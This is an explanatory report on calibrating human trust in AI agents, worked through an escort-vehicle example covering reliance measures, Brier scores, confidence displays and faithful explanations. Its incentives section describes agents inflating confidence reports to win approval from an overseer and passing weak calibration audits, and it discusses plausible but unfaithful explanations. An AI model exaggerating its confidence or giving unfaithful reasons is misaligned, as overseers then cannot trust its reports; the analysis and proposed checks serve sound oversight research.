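
*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust with a single overall rating, although calibration is how well trust matches the system's performance. To measure calibration, researchers have to know when users would be right to rely on the system.

Suppose that the escort supervisor gets the convoy out 75% of the time when she drives the vehicle manually. If escape is all that matters, she should rely on the vehicle's planner only when its chance of success is above 75%. Over 100 runs, the planner's chance is above that threshold in 60 and below it in 40. She makes these choices:

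| | Reliance warranted (60 runs) | Reliance not warranted (40 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the planner | 45 | 10 (misuse) |
| Drives manually | 15 (disuse) | 30 |

Her rate of disuse is 15/60, or 25%, and her rate of misuse is 10/40, also 25%. She makes the right choice in 75 runs.

Suppose a new display makes the planner look more capable in every run. The supervisor then relies on the planner in 54 of the 60 runs that warrant it and in 20 of the 40 that do not. Disuse falls to 10%, but misuse doubles to 50%. Reliance rises from 55 runs to 74, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust, yet right choices fall from 75 to 74. A display that made the planner look worse in every run would have the opposite effect. As Visser and colleagues point out, lower trust reduces overtrust but also reduces reliance in general. To reduce both errors, an assurance has to help the supervisor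 tell which runs warrant reliance.

The table counts every error equally, although some do more harm than others. Suppose the planner's chance of success is 90% in the 60 good runs and 50% in the other 40. Misuse then lowers the chance of success by 25 percentage points per run, and disuse lowers it by 15. The supervisor can expect 79.25 successes in 100 runs before the new display and 78.1 after it. If she always chose correctly, she could expect 84.

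Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide such losses into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from relying too much or too little overall. *Discrimination loss* comes from relying in the wrong cases. Let R be the expected result of ideal choices, B the result of the user's actual choices, and Rᵐ the best result possible for someone who relies as often as the user does but picks the best cases. Let Δ be the amount by which R exceeds the result of always choosing the agent or always choosing the human, whichever is better. Then:

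reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

In the escort example, driving manually every time gives 75 successes and using the planner every time gives 74, so Δ is 84 − 75 = 9. Before the new display, the supervisor relied on the planner in 55 runs. If all 55 had been good runs, she could have expected 83.25 successes. Her reliance loss is 0.75/9, or about 0.08, and her discrimination loss is 4/9, or about 0.44. She was relying on the planner about as often as she should, but in the wrong runs. With the new display, her reliance loss rises to 0.39 and her discrimination loss falls to 0.27. The total rises from 0.53 to 0.66 because the display led her to rely on the planner more often, when her main problem had been choosing the right runs.

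### Measuring appropriate reliance in experiments

In practice, researchers rarely know the agent's exact chance of success in each case, so many compare the user's decision with the correct answer instead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about German market listings, uses a table like the one above, with correct and incorrect advice as the columns. Following correct advice is "correct adherence" and following incorrect advice is "detrimental adherence". Rejecting incorrect advice is a "corrective override" and rejecting correct advice is a "detrimental override".

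This method is simple, but it judges decisions by information that the user did not have. In the escort example, a planner with a 90% chance of success will fail in about 6 of the 60 good runs, and relying on it in those runs was not misuse. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, similarly point out that someone who takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry may have made the right choice given the forecast. They argue that an experiment can call decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided, including how the researchers would score it. Of 39 studies that reported flawed AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

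Another problem is that people may agree with an agent without relying on it. If the supervisor and the planner independently choose the north exit, their agreement says nothing about her trust. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability of following the AI in cases where its recommendation differs from the person's own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used a pair of measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, to deal with this overlap:

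- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the user is wrong at first and the AI is right. It is the share of them in which the user changes to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the user is right at first and the AI is wrong. It is the share of them in which the user keeps the right answer.

Suppose the supervisor first picks the wrong exit in 20 runs where the planner recommends the right one, and changes her mind in 14 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 0.7. If she is right and the planner wrong in 10 other runs, and she keeps her choice in 6, her relative self-reliance is 0.6. The measures exclude runs in which both make the same choice.

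To calculate these scores, researchers need to know what the user would have decided alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice and could then revise their decision. A supervisor in the field often sees the planner's route first, so she may think about it less carefully than a participant who has already committed to an answer. The experiments also differ from real use in that 20 recruited laypeople or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI.

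Some researchers try to measure calibration while a system is running. In *CRIDIT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats a large difference as miscalibration. The trust estimate gives about 85% of the weight to whether users adopt the chatbot's outputs and 15% to their own ratings. In 144 logged steps across hiring, financial and legal tasks, they found that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. They concluded that calibration should use the underlying evidence and not the difference between two summary numbers. In the escort table, for example, the supervisor relies on the planner in 55 runs and should do so in 60, so the totals nearly match, but she makes the wrong choice in 25 runs.

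*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a learning algorithm to indicate when a person should rely on the AI. It assesses calibration by how much decisions improve and does not try to measure how much trust people feel. This fits Israelsen and Ahmed's emphasis on behaviour, but better decisions alone would not show whether an assurance had changed the user's trust.

### Showing that the assurance caused the change

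A supervisor may start to rely on the planner more appropriately because she has gained experience or because the runs have become easier. To show that an assurance made the difference, researchers need a randomly assigned control group that does the same task without it. If the assurance is a display, a third group could see a similar display with uninformative figures, to test whether people responded to the information or merely to the presence of a display.

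The agent's ability also has to vary. Suppose supervisors without the new display rely on the planner in 75% of good runs and 25% of bad ones, as in the table, while supervisors with the display rely on it in 90% and 50%. Researchers who tested only good runs would see reliance rise from 75% to 90% and report a success. If they tested both kinds, they would see that the difference in reliance between good and bad runs had shrunk from 50 percentage points to 40, so the display had made supervisors less selective.

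Behaviour over time matters because users learn from results. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot persuaded a growing share of the students it disagreed with when it was always right, from 80% to 95% over four conversations. When it was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. This learning depended on feedback. According to the summary of all four experiments, people followed helpful chatbots 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time with feedback, compared with 38% and 48% without it. An assurance that seems to work in a short test may therefore lose its effect once users see the outcomes, while users who never see them may continue to be misled.

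Raees and Papangelis found that few studies follow reliance as it develops. One suitable method, proposed in *Adjust for Trust*, is to ask people about their trust after each problem and compare the answer with their next decision. The decision cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer comes first, but something else, such as a recent failure, could affect both.

### Is calibration the right goal?

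All these measures assume that someone can say when reliance is appropriate. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this is often impossible. They accept trust calibration as a goal for "small-world" problems, in which the options, possible outcomes and aims are known. They object to it as a general goal for "large-world" problems, in which some of these are unknown or still changing.

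Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was well calibrated, but the length of the path was not her only concern. She could also have waited, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker. Benk and Sokol describe relying on advice as only one strategy for dealing with uncertainty, and argue that AI could also help people choose a strategy or work out their goals. They add that an AI may change a user's goals during the conversation, leaving no fixed standard for judging calibration.

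The objection applies to calibrating behaviour as much as to calibrating felt trust, because the escort table also needs a standard of correct reliance. Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formal definition, such as the one by Guo and colleagues. They answer that this definition assumes known utilities and a settled decision problem, which large-world problems lack.

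The formal approach is easier to defend than Benk and Sokol allow. If researchers cannot say what a good decision would be, they have no basis for calling a user's reliance misuse, and the formal definition exposes that gap. Hullman and colleagues would treat such studies as describing behaviour without judging its quality. Benk and Sokol object that this excludes the most interesting decisions from evaluation, but they admit that their own alternative, judging how people decide, is difficult to apply. Large-world decisions also contain smaller questions with definite answers. The hiker can still have calibrated trust in the tool's estimate of distance, provided she does not mistake it for advice about safety.

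This reply defends calibration for particular questions but doesn't answer Benk and Sokol's objection as it applies to the whole decision. The 75% threshold in the escort example assumes that the convoy must leave now and that the only choice is between the planner and manual control. If the supervisor could wait an hour for the pursuer to move on, relying on the planner might be a mistake even in some of the 60 runs classed in the table as warranting reliance.

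## What does a confidence report tell the user?

A confidence report is an agent's statement of how likely it is to be right or to succeed, such as the escape probability on the escort supervisor's screen. In the example above, the supervisor should use the planner when its chance of success is above 75% and drive manually when it is lower. She cannot observe that chance and must rely on the reported figure, so the report helps her only if it separates runs above the threshold from those below it.

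### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent's reports are *calibrated* if, among all the cases in which it reports a probability p, a share p succeeds. Suppose the vehicle reports an escape probability of 0.8 before each of 100 escorts, and 62 of the convoys escape. The reports were too high by 18 percentage points. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap, because if the true chance were 0.8, the number of escapes would nearly always fall between 72 and 88. Six escapes in ten escorts would be weak evidence of miscalibration, and a single failure is almost no evidence, since one convoy in five fails to escape even when a report of 0.8 is calibrated.

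Most agents report many different values, so evaluators group similar reports into bins and measure the gap between each bin's average confidence and its success rate. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If the vehicle also reports 0.6 before another 100 escorts and 60 of them succeed, the gap in that bin is zero and the overall error is 0.09.

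An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still not help the user choose between cases. If 62% of escorts succeed overall, a vehicle that always reports 0.62 is calibrated, but it gives the same report for an empty road as for one blocked by the pursuer.

The *Brier score* penalises this kind of report as well as overconfidence. It is the average of (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. Suppose 50 of the 100 escorts use open routes, where 45 succeed, and the other 50 use guarded routes, where 17 succeed. When the supervisor drives manually, she gets the convoy out 75% of the time on either kind of route. The table compares three ways the same vehicle could report its confidence, assuming she relies on the planner whenever the reported probability is above 0.75.

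| Report | Calibration error | Brier score | Expected escapes in 100 escorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 every time | 0.18 | 0.268 | 62 |
| 0.62 every time | 0 | 0.236 | 75 |
| 0.9 on open routes, 0.34 on guarded ones | 0 | 0.157 | 82.5 |

The first report leads her to use the planner every time, and the second leads her never to use it. Only the third lets her use the planner where it is better than she is. The second and third are equally well calibrated and differ only in *discrimination*, which is how well a report separates successes from failures. One way to measure discrimination is to pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. With the third report, the success had the higher confidence in 63% of pairs and the lower confidence in 4%, and the rest were ties.

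The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is p and the agent reports q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. An agent whose only goal is a low Brier score should therefore report its exact belief. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

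### Noise and lack of knowledge

The vehicle could report the same figure, 0.5, for two different reasons. It may have an accurate model of the network and of the pursuer, who picks one of two exits at random. More study of the network would then not change the figure. Or it may have no data on networks like this one. In that case the true chance might be 0.9 or 0.1, and a few more sensor readings could show which. A supervisor who knew the reason would look for another route in the first case and might wait for more data in the second.

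Researchers call uncertainty from noise, such as noise in the input, *aleatoric*, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge, such as uncertainty about the model, *epistemic*. Israelsen and Ahmed swap the two labels when they describe work by Kendall and Gal, who displayed both kinds of uncertainty for each pixel of an image.

Running more simulations does not show whether the model behind them is right. When the vehicle simulates its plan 1,000 times and escapes in 800 runs, its estimated chance of escape is 80%, with an error of only about one percentage point from the limited number of runs. But if the planner wrongly assumes that the pursuer wanders at random, a million runs would shrink that error without correcting the one caused by the assumption.

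Some methods can detect that kind of error. Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models, give wider uncertainty estimates for inputs further from their training data, so a vehicle using one could report less confidence in an unfamiliar network. Kathryn Laskey proposed comparing a model with a simple rival and revising the model when the rival explains the data much better. Suppose the planner's model gives the pursuer a one-in-three chance of taking the road towards an exit at each junction, while the rival gives a two-in-three chance. If the pursuer turns towards an exit six times in a row, the data are 2⁶ = 64 times more probable under the rival, and the planner's escape probabilities are no longer credible.

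An agent can sometimes estimate its accuracy without learning whether its answers were right. Mitchell and colleagues, whose method Israelsen and Ahmed describe, use at least three classifiers that are better than chance and make independent errors. If two such classifiers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, they will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they will agree 68% of the time. Conversely, if three equally accurate classifiers are compared and each pair agrees 68% of the time, each classifier must be right 80% of the time. However, if all three learned from the same flawed data, they will make the same mistakes and agree more often, and the estimate will be too high.

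### Machine self-confidence and its five factors

*Machine self-confidence* is a proposed composite report in which a planning agent estimates its own ability to complete a task, allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state and its own reasoning. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* divides the estimate into five factors: whether the agent has interpreted the user's command correctly, whether its model and data fit the real world, whether its solver (the algorithm that computes the plan) is good enough for the task, whether the expected outcomes are favourable, and what its past record suggests. The total is given on an arbitrary scale from −1 (no confidence) to 1 (complete confidence). In their later overview, Israelsen and colleagues call the first two factors alignment quality and model quality.

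A merged score can hide which factor is low, as in the delivery task with the unfinished policy, and therefore what the supervisor should do about it. If the vehicle has misunderstood the command, she should restate it. If the solver is weak, she can give it more time, and if the network itself is dangerous, she should call off the mission. The 2018 paper compares solver quality to an athlete's ability and expected outcome to the state of the game. A good athlete may know that the match is already lost when a poor one might be too naive to judge the score correctly.

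Users also can't check the score's calibration by counting successes, because the score isn't a probability. The outcome factor, for example, compares the expected amount by which results exceed a minimum acceptable reward with the expected amount by which they fall short. Suppose two routes each have an 80% chance of beating the minimum by 10 points. On the first, failure means falling 10 points short, so the ratio is (0.8 × 10)/(0.2 × 10) = 4 and the score is positive. On the second, failure means falling 100 points short, so the ratio is 0.4 and the score is negative. The scores are useful to a supervisor who cares how bad a failure would be, but she couldn't recover the 80% from either one.

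The factors need not share a scale. The paper's formula for solver quality gives values from 0 to 2, where 1 means the solver does as well as a trusted reference solver. The reference does not have to be optimal, so a score of 1 could mean both are poor. The score also depends on the range of rewards the designers use for comparison. In one toy example, the same gap between two solvers gives a score of 0.667 with a wide range and 0.002 with a narrow one.

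Reports of this kind can still help users decide. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, describe a study in which 255 online participants supervised a simulated delivery truck that had to avoid a motorcycle gang. In each of 40 tasks, they decided only whether to dispatch the truck. Participants who saw the outcome factor, the solver factor or both achieved much better delivery scores. The reports also raised self-reported trust, though less strongly, and hardly affected decision time. Participants saw the numerical scores converted to verbal ratings, which suggests that a coarse report may be enough for a yes-or-no decision. At that time, researchers had worked out only these two of the five factors, and had assumed that the other three were ideal.

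### What people do with a confidence figure

In 2013, Kaniarasu and colleagues studied whether a confidence indicator could keep an operator's trust in a robot in line with the robot's performance. Later experiments tested such cues on people who do not operate the machine.

In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 26 participants on a virtual street at night, where a driverless car approached at 30 km/h. Each participant crossed the street in four conditions. In two, the car braked smoothly and a screen on its front showed the words "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car had no screen and signalled its confidence through its motion. It slowed down, sped up again and then stopped, more abruptly when its confidence was supposed to be low. In all four conditions, it projected a green zebra crossing onto the road when it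 stopped.

Participants trusted the car more when it displayed a percentage than when it signalled by its motion (p = 0.001), and more when its confidence was high than when it was low (p = 0.003). They also felt safer with the percentage display and with high confidence. In interviews, 12 of the 26 said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. One said they would feel insecure crossing a street even at 95%.

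These results show that a percentage can change trust, but not that it makes trust more accurate. The researchers invented the percentages and the car always stopped, so participants who trusted the car less when it showed 20% had no better sense of how reliable it was. Every condition included some confidence cue, so the experiment cannot show whether a percentage is better than no cue. The smooth braking may also explain part of the percentage's advantage. On average, participants judged the car more confident when its screen showed 20% than when it signalled through motion.

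The meaning of the figure was also unclear. Seven participants took it as the car's confidence or certainty, six as its accuracy in detecting a pedestrian, and four as its battery level. A pedestrian needs the probability that the car will stop, not the probability that it has detected her. A car might assign a 99% probability to someone standing at the kerb and still be unable to predict whether she is about to cross. A probability can be calibrated only with respect to a stated event, so if a display doesn't state the event, the user has to guess what the figure means.

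Even a well-calibrated confidence figure can affect how users see themselves in unwanted ways. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight personal details, such as age and occupation. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 alone again, and rated their confidence in each answer. The AI was right on 80% of its questions and reported an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated overall. The participants were right only 64% of the time on their own.

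Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it (a standardised effect of 0.42), and was still closer than at the start after they returned to working alone (0.30). Their accuracy did not improve. The shift in confidence was about the same whether the AI advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched. When participants learned after each question whether they had been right, the shift was smaller and did not clearly persist into the last stage. No group worked through all three stages without the AI, so practice may explain some of the change.

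For most participants, the drift made their confidence a worse match for their accuracy. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence level made them more overconfident. In the first stage, more accurate participants had been slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship disappeared in the later stages.

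This matters to the escort supervisor because she has to compare two probabilities. Suppose the planner reports an 80% chance of success, and her actual chance on this road is 65%. If a month of seeing the planner's high figures has raised her estimate of her own chance to 85%, she will drive manually and reduce the chance of success by 15 percentage points, even though every figure on the screen was correct. Li and colleagues found a similar loss in the version with equal partners, where a rule automatically adopted the more confident answer. Worse calibration among participants tended to go with less accurate final decisions (a correlation of −0.43). Telling users their own success rate alongside the agent's might therefore improve their decisions more than further improving the agent's report would.

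### How well agents' confidence matched success in 2026

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 language models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight booking. They attempted each task five times and rated their confidence in the result after finishing.

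Many of the older models were poorly calibrated, but recent ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, reported confidence levels much closer to their success rates. Discrimination had also generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it had not improved noticeably, and in some of the newest models it was worse. Agents on GAIA had therefore become somewhat more like the vehicle that always reports 0.62. If an agent succeeds in 75 of 100 tasks and reports about 0.75 each time, its user knows that roughly 25 results are wrong but would have to check all 100 to find them.

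Some of an agent's apparent overconfidence may come from errors in the benchmark. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys. An agent that confidently solves a task with a wrong answer key is marked wrong and looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much better calibrated on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

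The agents also gave their ratings only after finishing. These ratings can help a user decide whether to accept a result, but they come too late for the escort supervisor, who has to choose before the convoy sets off. An agent that has finished a task has also seen how it went, so its ratings may be well calibrated then but not beforehand.

### Why incentives distort reports

The Brier score rewards honest reports only if the agent has no other interest in the number. Suppose the agent also gains λ times its reported confidence q, perhaps because people who rate its answers during training prefer confident ones. With a true chance of success p, its expected payoff is

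V(q) = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + λq

The derivative with respect to q is −2(q − p) + λ. It is zero at

q = p + λ/2

This is a maximum because the second derivative is −2. With p = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, the agent's best report is 0.8. Compared with reporting 0.7, this worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01, from 0.21 to 0.22, and raises its reward for confidence by 0.02. A small exaggeration adds more reward than penalty because the reward grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration, while the penalty grows with its square.

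A user who knew λ could subtract 0.1 from every report and recover the agent's true chance of success, except near the top of the scale, where the agent reports 1 whether its true chance is 0.9 or 0.99. But users are unlikely to know λ, and it may change when a company retrains its model. An agent can also inflate its reports without meaning to deceive anyone. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) derive the same shift in more general notation and point out that a training process can favour inflated reports even if the agent has no explicit access to its true chance of success. They add that the usual methods of training language models on human preferences do not score the accuracy of confidence reports, so nothing in those methods limits the inflation.

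The incentive changes when a supervisor approves only plans above a certain confidence. Suppose the escort vehicle must report at least 0.75 to proceed, and approval is worth 0.01 to it on the Brier scale. A vehicle with a true chance of 0.7 loses (0.75 − 0.7)² = 0.0025 by reporting 0.75, so it gains by exaggerating. So does every vehicle with a true chance between 0.65 and 0.75. Below 0.65, the penalty exceeds the reward and the vehicle reports honestly. The reports are therefore least reliable when the true chance is just below the threshold, where the supervisor most needs them.

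She can compensate by raising the threshold to 0.85. Vehicles with a true chance between 0.75 and 0.85 will then exaggerate just enough to pass, but exaggerating that much will not be worthwhile for those below 0.75. Lovén and colleagues prove that, in their model, raising the threshold this way approves exactly the right plans, and that no rule that makes the probability of approval rise linearly with reported confidence can do the same. The method works only if the value of approval is stable and fairly small. If approval were worth more than 0.0625 in this example, even some vehicles with a true chance below 0.75 would report 1, and no threshold could separate them from the vehicles that should be approved. The method may also fail if approval is worth more on some missions than on others.

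The reports can be inaccurate even when the supervisor's approvals are correct. A vehicle with a 75% chance of success now displays 85%. If the supervisor knows that she would have an 80% chance of success driving this road herself, the display will lead her to let the vehicle drive when she should take over.

### The credibility trilemma

Lovén and colleagues' main theorem concerns an agent that must report its confidence before it acts. The agent knows the true chance of success of each action and the overseer does not. The overseer is more likely to approve an action when the agent reports higher confidence, and on some tasks the most useful action has a true chance below the approval threshold. The theorem states that no agent can then do all of the following:

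- choose the most useful action on every task (helpfulness)
- report the true chance of success in every single case (calibration)
- get approval every time (autonomy)

Suppose the escort vehicle can take a direct route with a 0.7 chance of escape or a long detour with a 0.9 chance, and speed matters enough to make the direct route more useful. The supervisor approves only plans with a reported chance of at least 0.75. If the vehicle chooses the direct route and reports 0.7, the supervisor will refuse it. If it reports 0.75 instead, it gets approval with a false report. If it chooses the detour and honestly reports 0.9, it gets approval for the less useful plan. With a sharp threshold, the vehicle can achieve any two of the more useful plan, an honest report and approval, but combining honesty with approval requires a safe enough alternative.

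The proof is short and does not depend on incentives. The result is less alarming than the word "impossibility" suggests. An overseer sets a threshold to stop actions that are too likely to fail, so an honest agent is supposed to lose some autonomy on hard tasks. Lovén and colleagues call the result a structural trade-off, not a catastrophic failure. The results about incentives are more worrying, because they explain why an agent that gains from autonomy would tend to give up calibration rather than autonomy.

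The theorem uses a stricter definition of calibration than the one at the start of this section, which requires only that a share p of the cases reported at p succeed. Under the weaker definition, the trilemma doesn't always hold. Suppose half of the escorts have a 0.95 chance of success and half have 0.65. A vehicle that always reports 0.8 is right on average, clears the 0.75 threshold every time and can always take the most useful route. It has all three properties only because its report no longer helps the supervisor to stop the escorts with a 0.65 chance. Lovén and colleagues warn that common calibration audits measure this weaker property, so an agent could pass one while reporting the same confidence for its bad cases as for its good ones.

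They also tested their predictions in an experiment with 540 configurations, using a rule that selected one of several answers from a language model. The results confirmed all five hypotheses, and further tests on two other model families agreed. However, the selection rule used the kind of payoff the theory describes, with a reward for passing the threshold. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a payoff inflates confidence, but it does not show how strong the incentive is in the agents people use.

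### Separating the report from the reward

One remedy is to assign the report to a part of the system that does not benefit from approval. Lovén and colleagues propose a separate critic that estimates the chance of success and is rewarded only for accuracy. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the critic needs the same information as the agent, and small errors in its estimates can matter more than its score suggests. For example, a typical error of 0.05 would add only 0.0025 to the critic's Brier score, but a plan with a true chance of 0.72 would pass a threshold of 0.75 about 27% of the time.

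They also propose committing the agent in advance to handing over every task below the threshold to a person or a more capable system. No useful work is lost if the delegate can do the task as well as the best agent could. But the agent would still gain by exaggerating and keeping the task, so the rule works only if someone can enforce it. In the escort example, the natural delegate is the supervisor, who succeeds only 75% of the time.

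An independent tester or the operator's own organisation could also measure the agent's reliability by logging each confidence report with its outcome, and show the supervisor this record beside each new report. For example, she might see that the vehicle reports 0.8 and that 62 of the last 100 escorts succeeded when it reported 0.8. The record lets her correct for exaggeration, whatever its cause, without knowing λ. It is probably the best check on a confidence report that she can get, unless engineers can prove a bound on the chance of failure.

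Its main drawback is the number of cases it requires. Lovén and colleagues show that the number needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting one half as large takes about four times as many cases. By their simple bound, about 600 runs are enough to tell a true chance of 0.7 from a reported 0.8 with at most a 5% risk of error either way, and a more exact calculation gives about 200. A company whose agent handles thousands of customer requests a day could collect enough cases in an afternoon, but an escort team might not run 200 missions before the next software update changes the planner. The log should also separate open routes from guarded ones, because the overall success rate for escorts reported at 0.8 could be exactly 0.8 even if half of the missions were much more dangerous than reported.

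## What does an explanation assure the user of?

An explanation gives the user a reason for what an agent did. It may help the escort supervisor judge a particular turn and foresee the next one, provided that the reason is the real one. Users usually cannot check whether it is.

### Readable models and explained models

Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish between a model the user can read and an explanation produced afterwards. Which of the two the supervisor has affects what they can predict.

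Suppose the exit lies straight ahead, but the escort vehicle turns left. The supervisor opens the decision tree that chooses its turns and finds two rules about the road ahead:

1. If the pursuer is on it with a probability above 0.2, turn off.
2. If the last sensor reading from it is more than ten minutes old, turn off.

The vehicle had estimated the probability at only 0.1, but the last reading was 14 minutes old, so the second rule caused the turn. The supervisor can now predict what the vehicle will do in situations she has never seen. It will go straight if the probability is 0.15 and the reading is three minutes old, and it will avoid any road whose sensor has failed, even if the road is empty. She also knows that a fresh reading would have changed its route.

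Now suppose a neural network chooses the same turns, and a separate program writes, "I turned left to avoid the pursuer." The supervisor will expect the vehicle to go straight whenever the pursuer is probably elsewhere, and she will be wrong at every junction with a failed sensor. The sentence "I turned left because the last reading was 14 minutes old" would be better because it gives the cause. But it omits the ten-minute limit, so she still could not tell what the vehicle would do if the reading were eight minutes old.

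A readable model has limits too. The first rule uses a probability that comes from a long Bayesian calculation, so the supervisor can read the rule but can't check the probability. A decision tree can also have thousands of branches, which is too many for a person to read in practice.

Some methods approximate a complicated model with a simple one to try to get the benefits of both. Israelsen and Ahmed describe work by Rüping that combines a simple model of a system's general behaviour with more complex models of particular regions. The simple model alone can be accurate overall and still fail when the user needs it. If the vehicle takes the shortest route at 96 of 100 junctions, the statement "it takes the shortest route" is right 96% of the time but wrong at the four junctions the supervisor would ask about.

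### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the factors that caused the decision, and *plausible* if the user finds it convincing. "I turned left to avoid the pursuer" is plausible but unfaithful. The sentence about the old reading is faithful, but it may puzzle a supervisor who doesn't know that the vehicle treats old readings as less reliable.

Engineers can test faithfulness by changing the factor that the explanation cites. If they rerun the junction in a simulator with a fresh reading and the vehicle goes straight on, the age of the reading was a cause of the turn. If they move the pursuer to the far side of the network and the vehicle still turns left, avoiding the pursuer was not the reason. The supervisor can't run these tests during a mission, so she can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. Studies that ask people only whether they understood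 an explanation also measure plausibility.

### A robot that explained its planning model

One way to make explanations more faithful is to generate them from the model that chooses the actions. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, did this for a simulated scouting robot. Its planner was a partially observable Markov decision process, like the escort vehicle's. The researchers wrote a sentence template for each part of the model, and the robot filled in the current values. The escort vehicle could use the same templates:

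| Part of the model | Possible sentence from the escort vehicle |
|---|---|
| Chosen action | "I recommend turning left." |
| Belief about the world | "I am 70% confident that the pursuer is south of the river." |
| Likely outcomes | "There is a 25% chance of capture if we go straight on." |
| Sensor reading | "The bridge sensor has detected a vehicle." |
| Sensor reliability | "That sensor misses 5% of passing vehicles." |
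| Reward | "Turning left is safer but will slow us down a little." |

To fill in the chance of capture, the planner averages over the places where the pursuer might be:

P(capture | a) = Σₛ b(s) · P(capture | s, a)

Suppose going straight on leads to capture 60% of the time if the pursuer is north of the river and 10% of the time if it is south. If the probability is 30% for north and 70% for south, the chance of capture is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. The sentence is faithful to the part of the model it describes, because the planner uses the same number to choose its action. But each template covers only one part, and the user has to work out which part determined the action.

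Wang and colleagues tested two of these explanations. Participants carried out three missions, searching eight buildings in each. The robot scanned each building first and called it safe or dangerous. Participants could then spend time putting on protective gear or go straight in, but if they met danger without the gear, they died and had to restart the mission. The high-ability robot was always right. The low-ability robot had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

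Some robots gave only their verdict. Others added either a confidence figure or the readings from their chemical sensor, camera and microphone. The analysis covered 140 people, each of whom worked with one of the six robots.

| Robot | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Correct decisions | Mission success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | None | 4.31 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Low ability | Confidence | 6.15 | 91.9% | 97.1% |
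| Low ability | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| High ability | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| High ability | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| High ability | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the low-ability robot, both explanations significantly improved all three measures. With the high-ability robot, neither made a significant difference to any of them.

The explanations helped because their content changed when the robot was likely to be wrong. If the camera missed a gunman, the microphone could still pick up an unfriendly conversation, and the conflict between the two lowered the robot's confidence. Participants made better decisions when the low-ability robot explained itself, although how often they followed its advice did not change significantly. The explanations seem to have helped them choose which advice to follow.

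The trust ratings are harder to interpret. When the robots reported their confidence, people trusted the faulty robot's ability (6.15) almost as much as the perfect robot's (6.18), although the faulty one made errors in about one case in six. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the robot more useful, which is a fair reason to trust it more. But participants who kept that trust on a mission without the explanations would rely on the robot too much.

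The confidence figure also raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot's decisions, from 3.66 to 5.51 out of 7. Wang and colleagues find this worrying because the figure does not show how the robot decides. Someone who saw only the figure could not have worked out that the camera needed repair.

A faithful explanation did not always help people. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports what appear to be the same groups plus one more kind of explanation, which gave readings from the chemical sensor and camera but not the microphone. With the low-ability robot, people who received this explanation succeeded in 43.0% of missions, no better than those who received none. When the camera reported nothing, they had no other reading to help them decide whether to put on the gear.

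The companion paper excluded 18 people for incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If they were less careful than the other participants, excluding them would make explanations look more helpful than they were, but 18 people are too few to account for the whole gap in mission success.

### Competition with observed reliability

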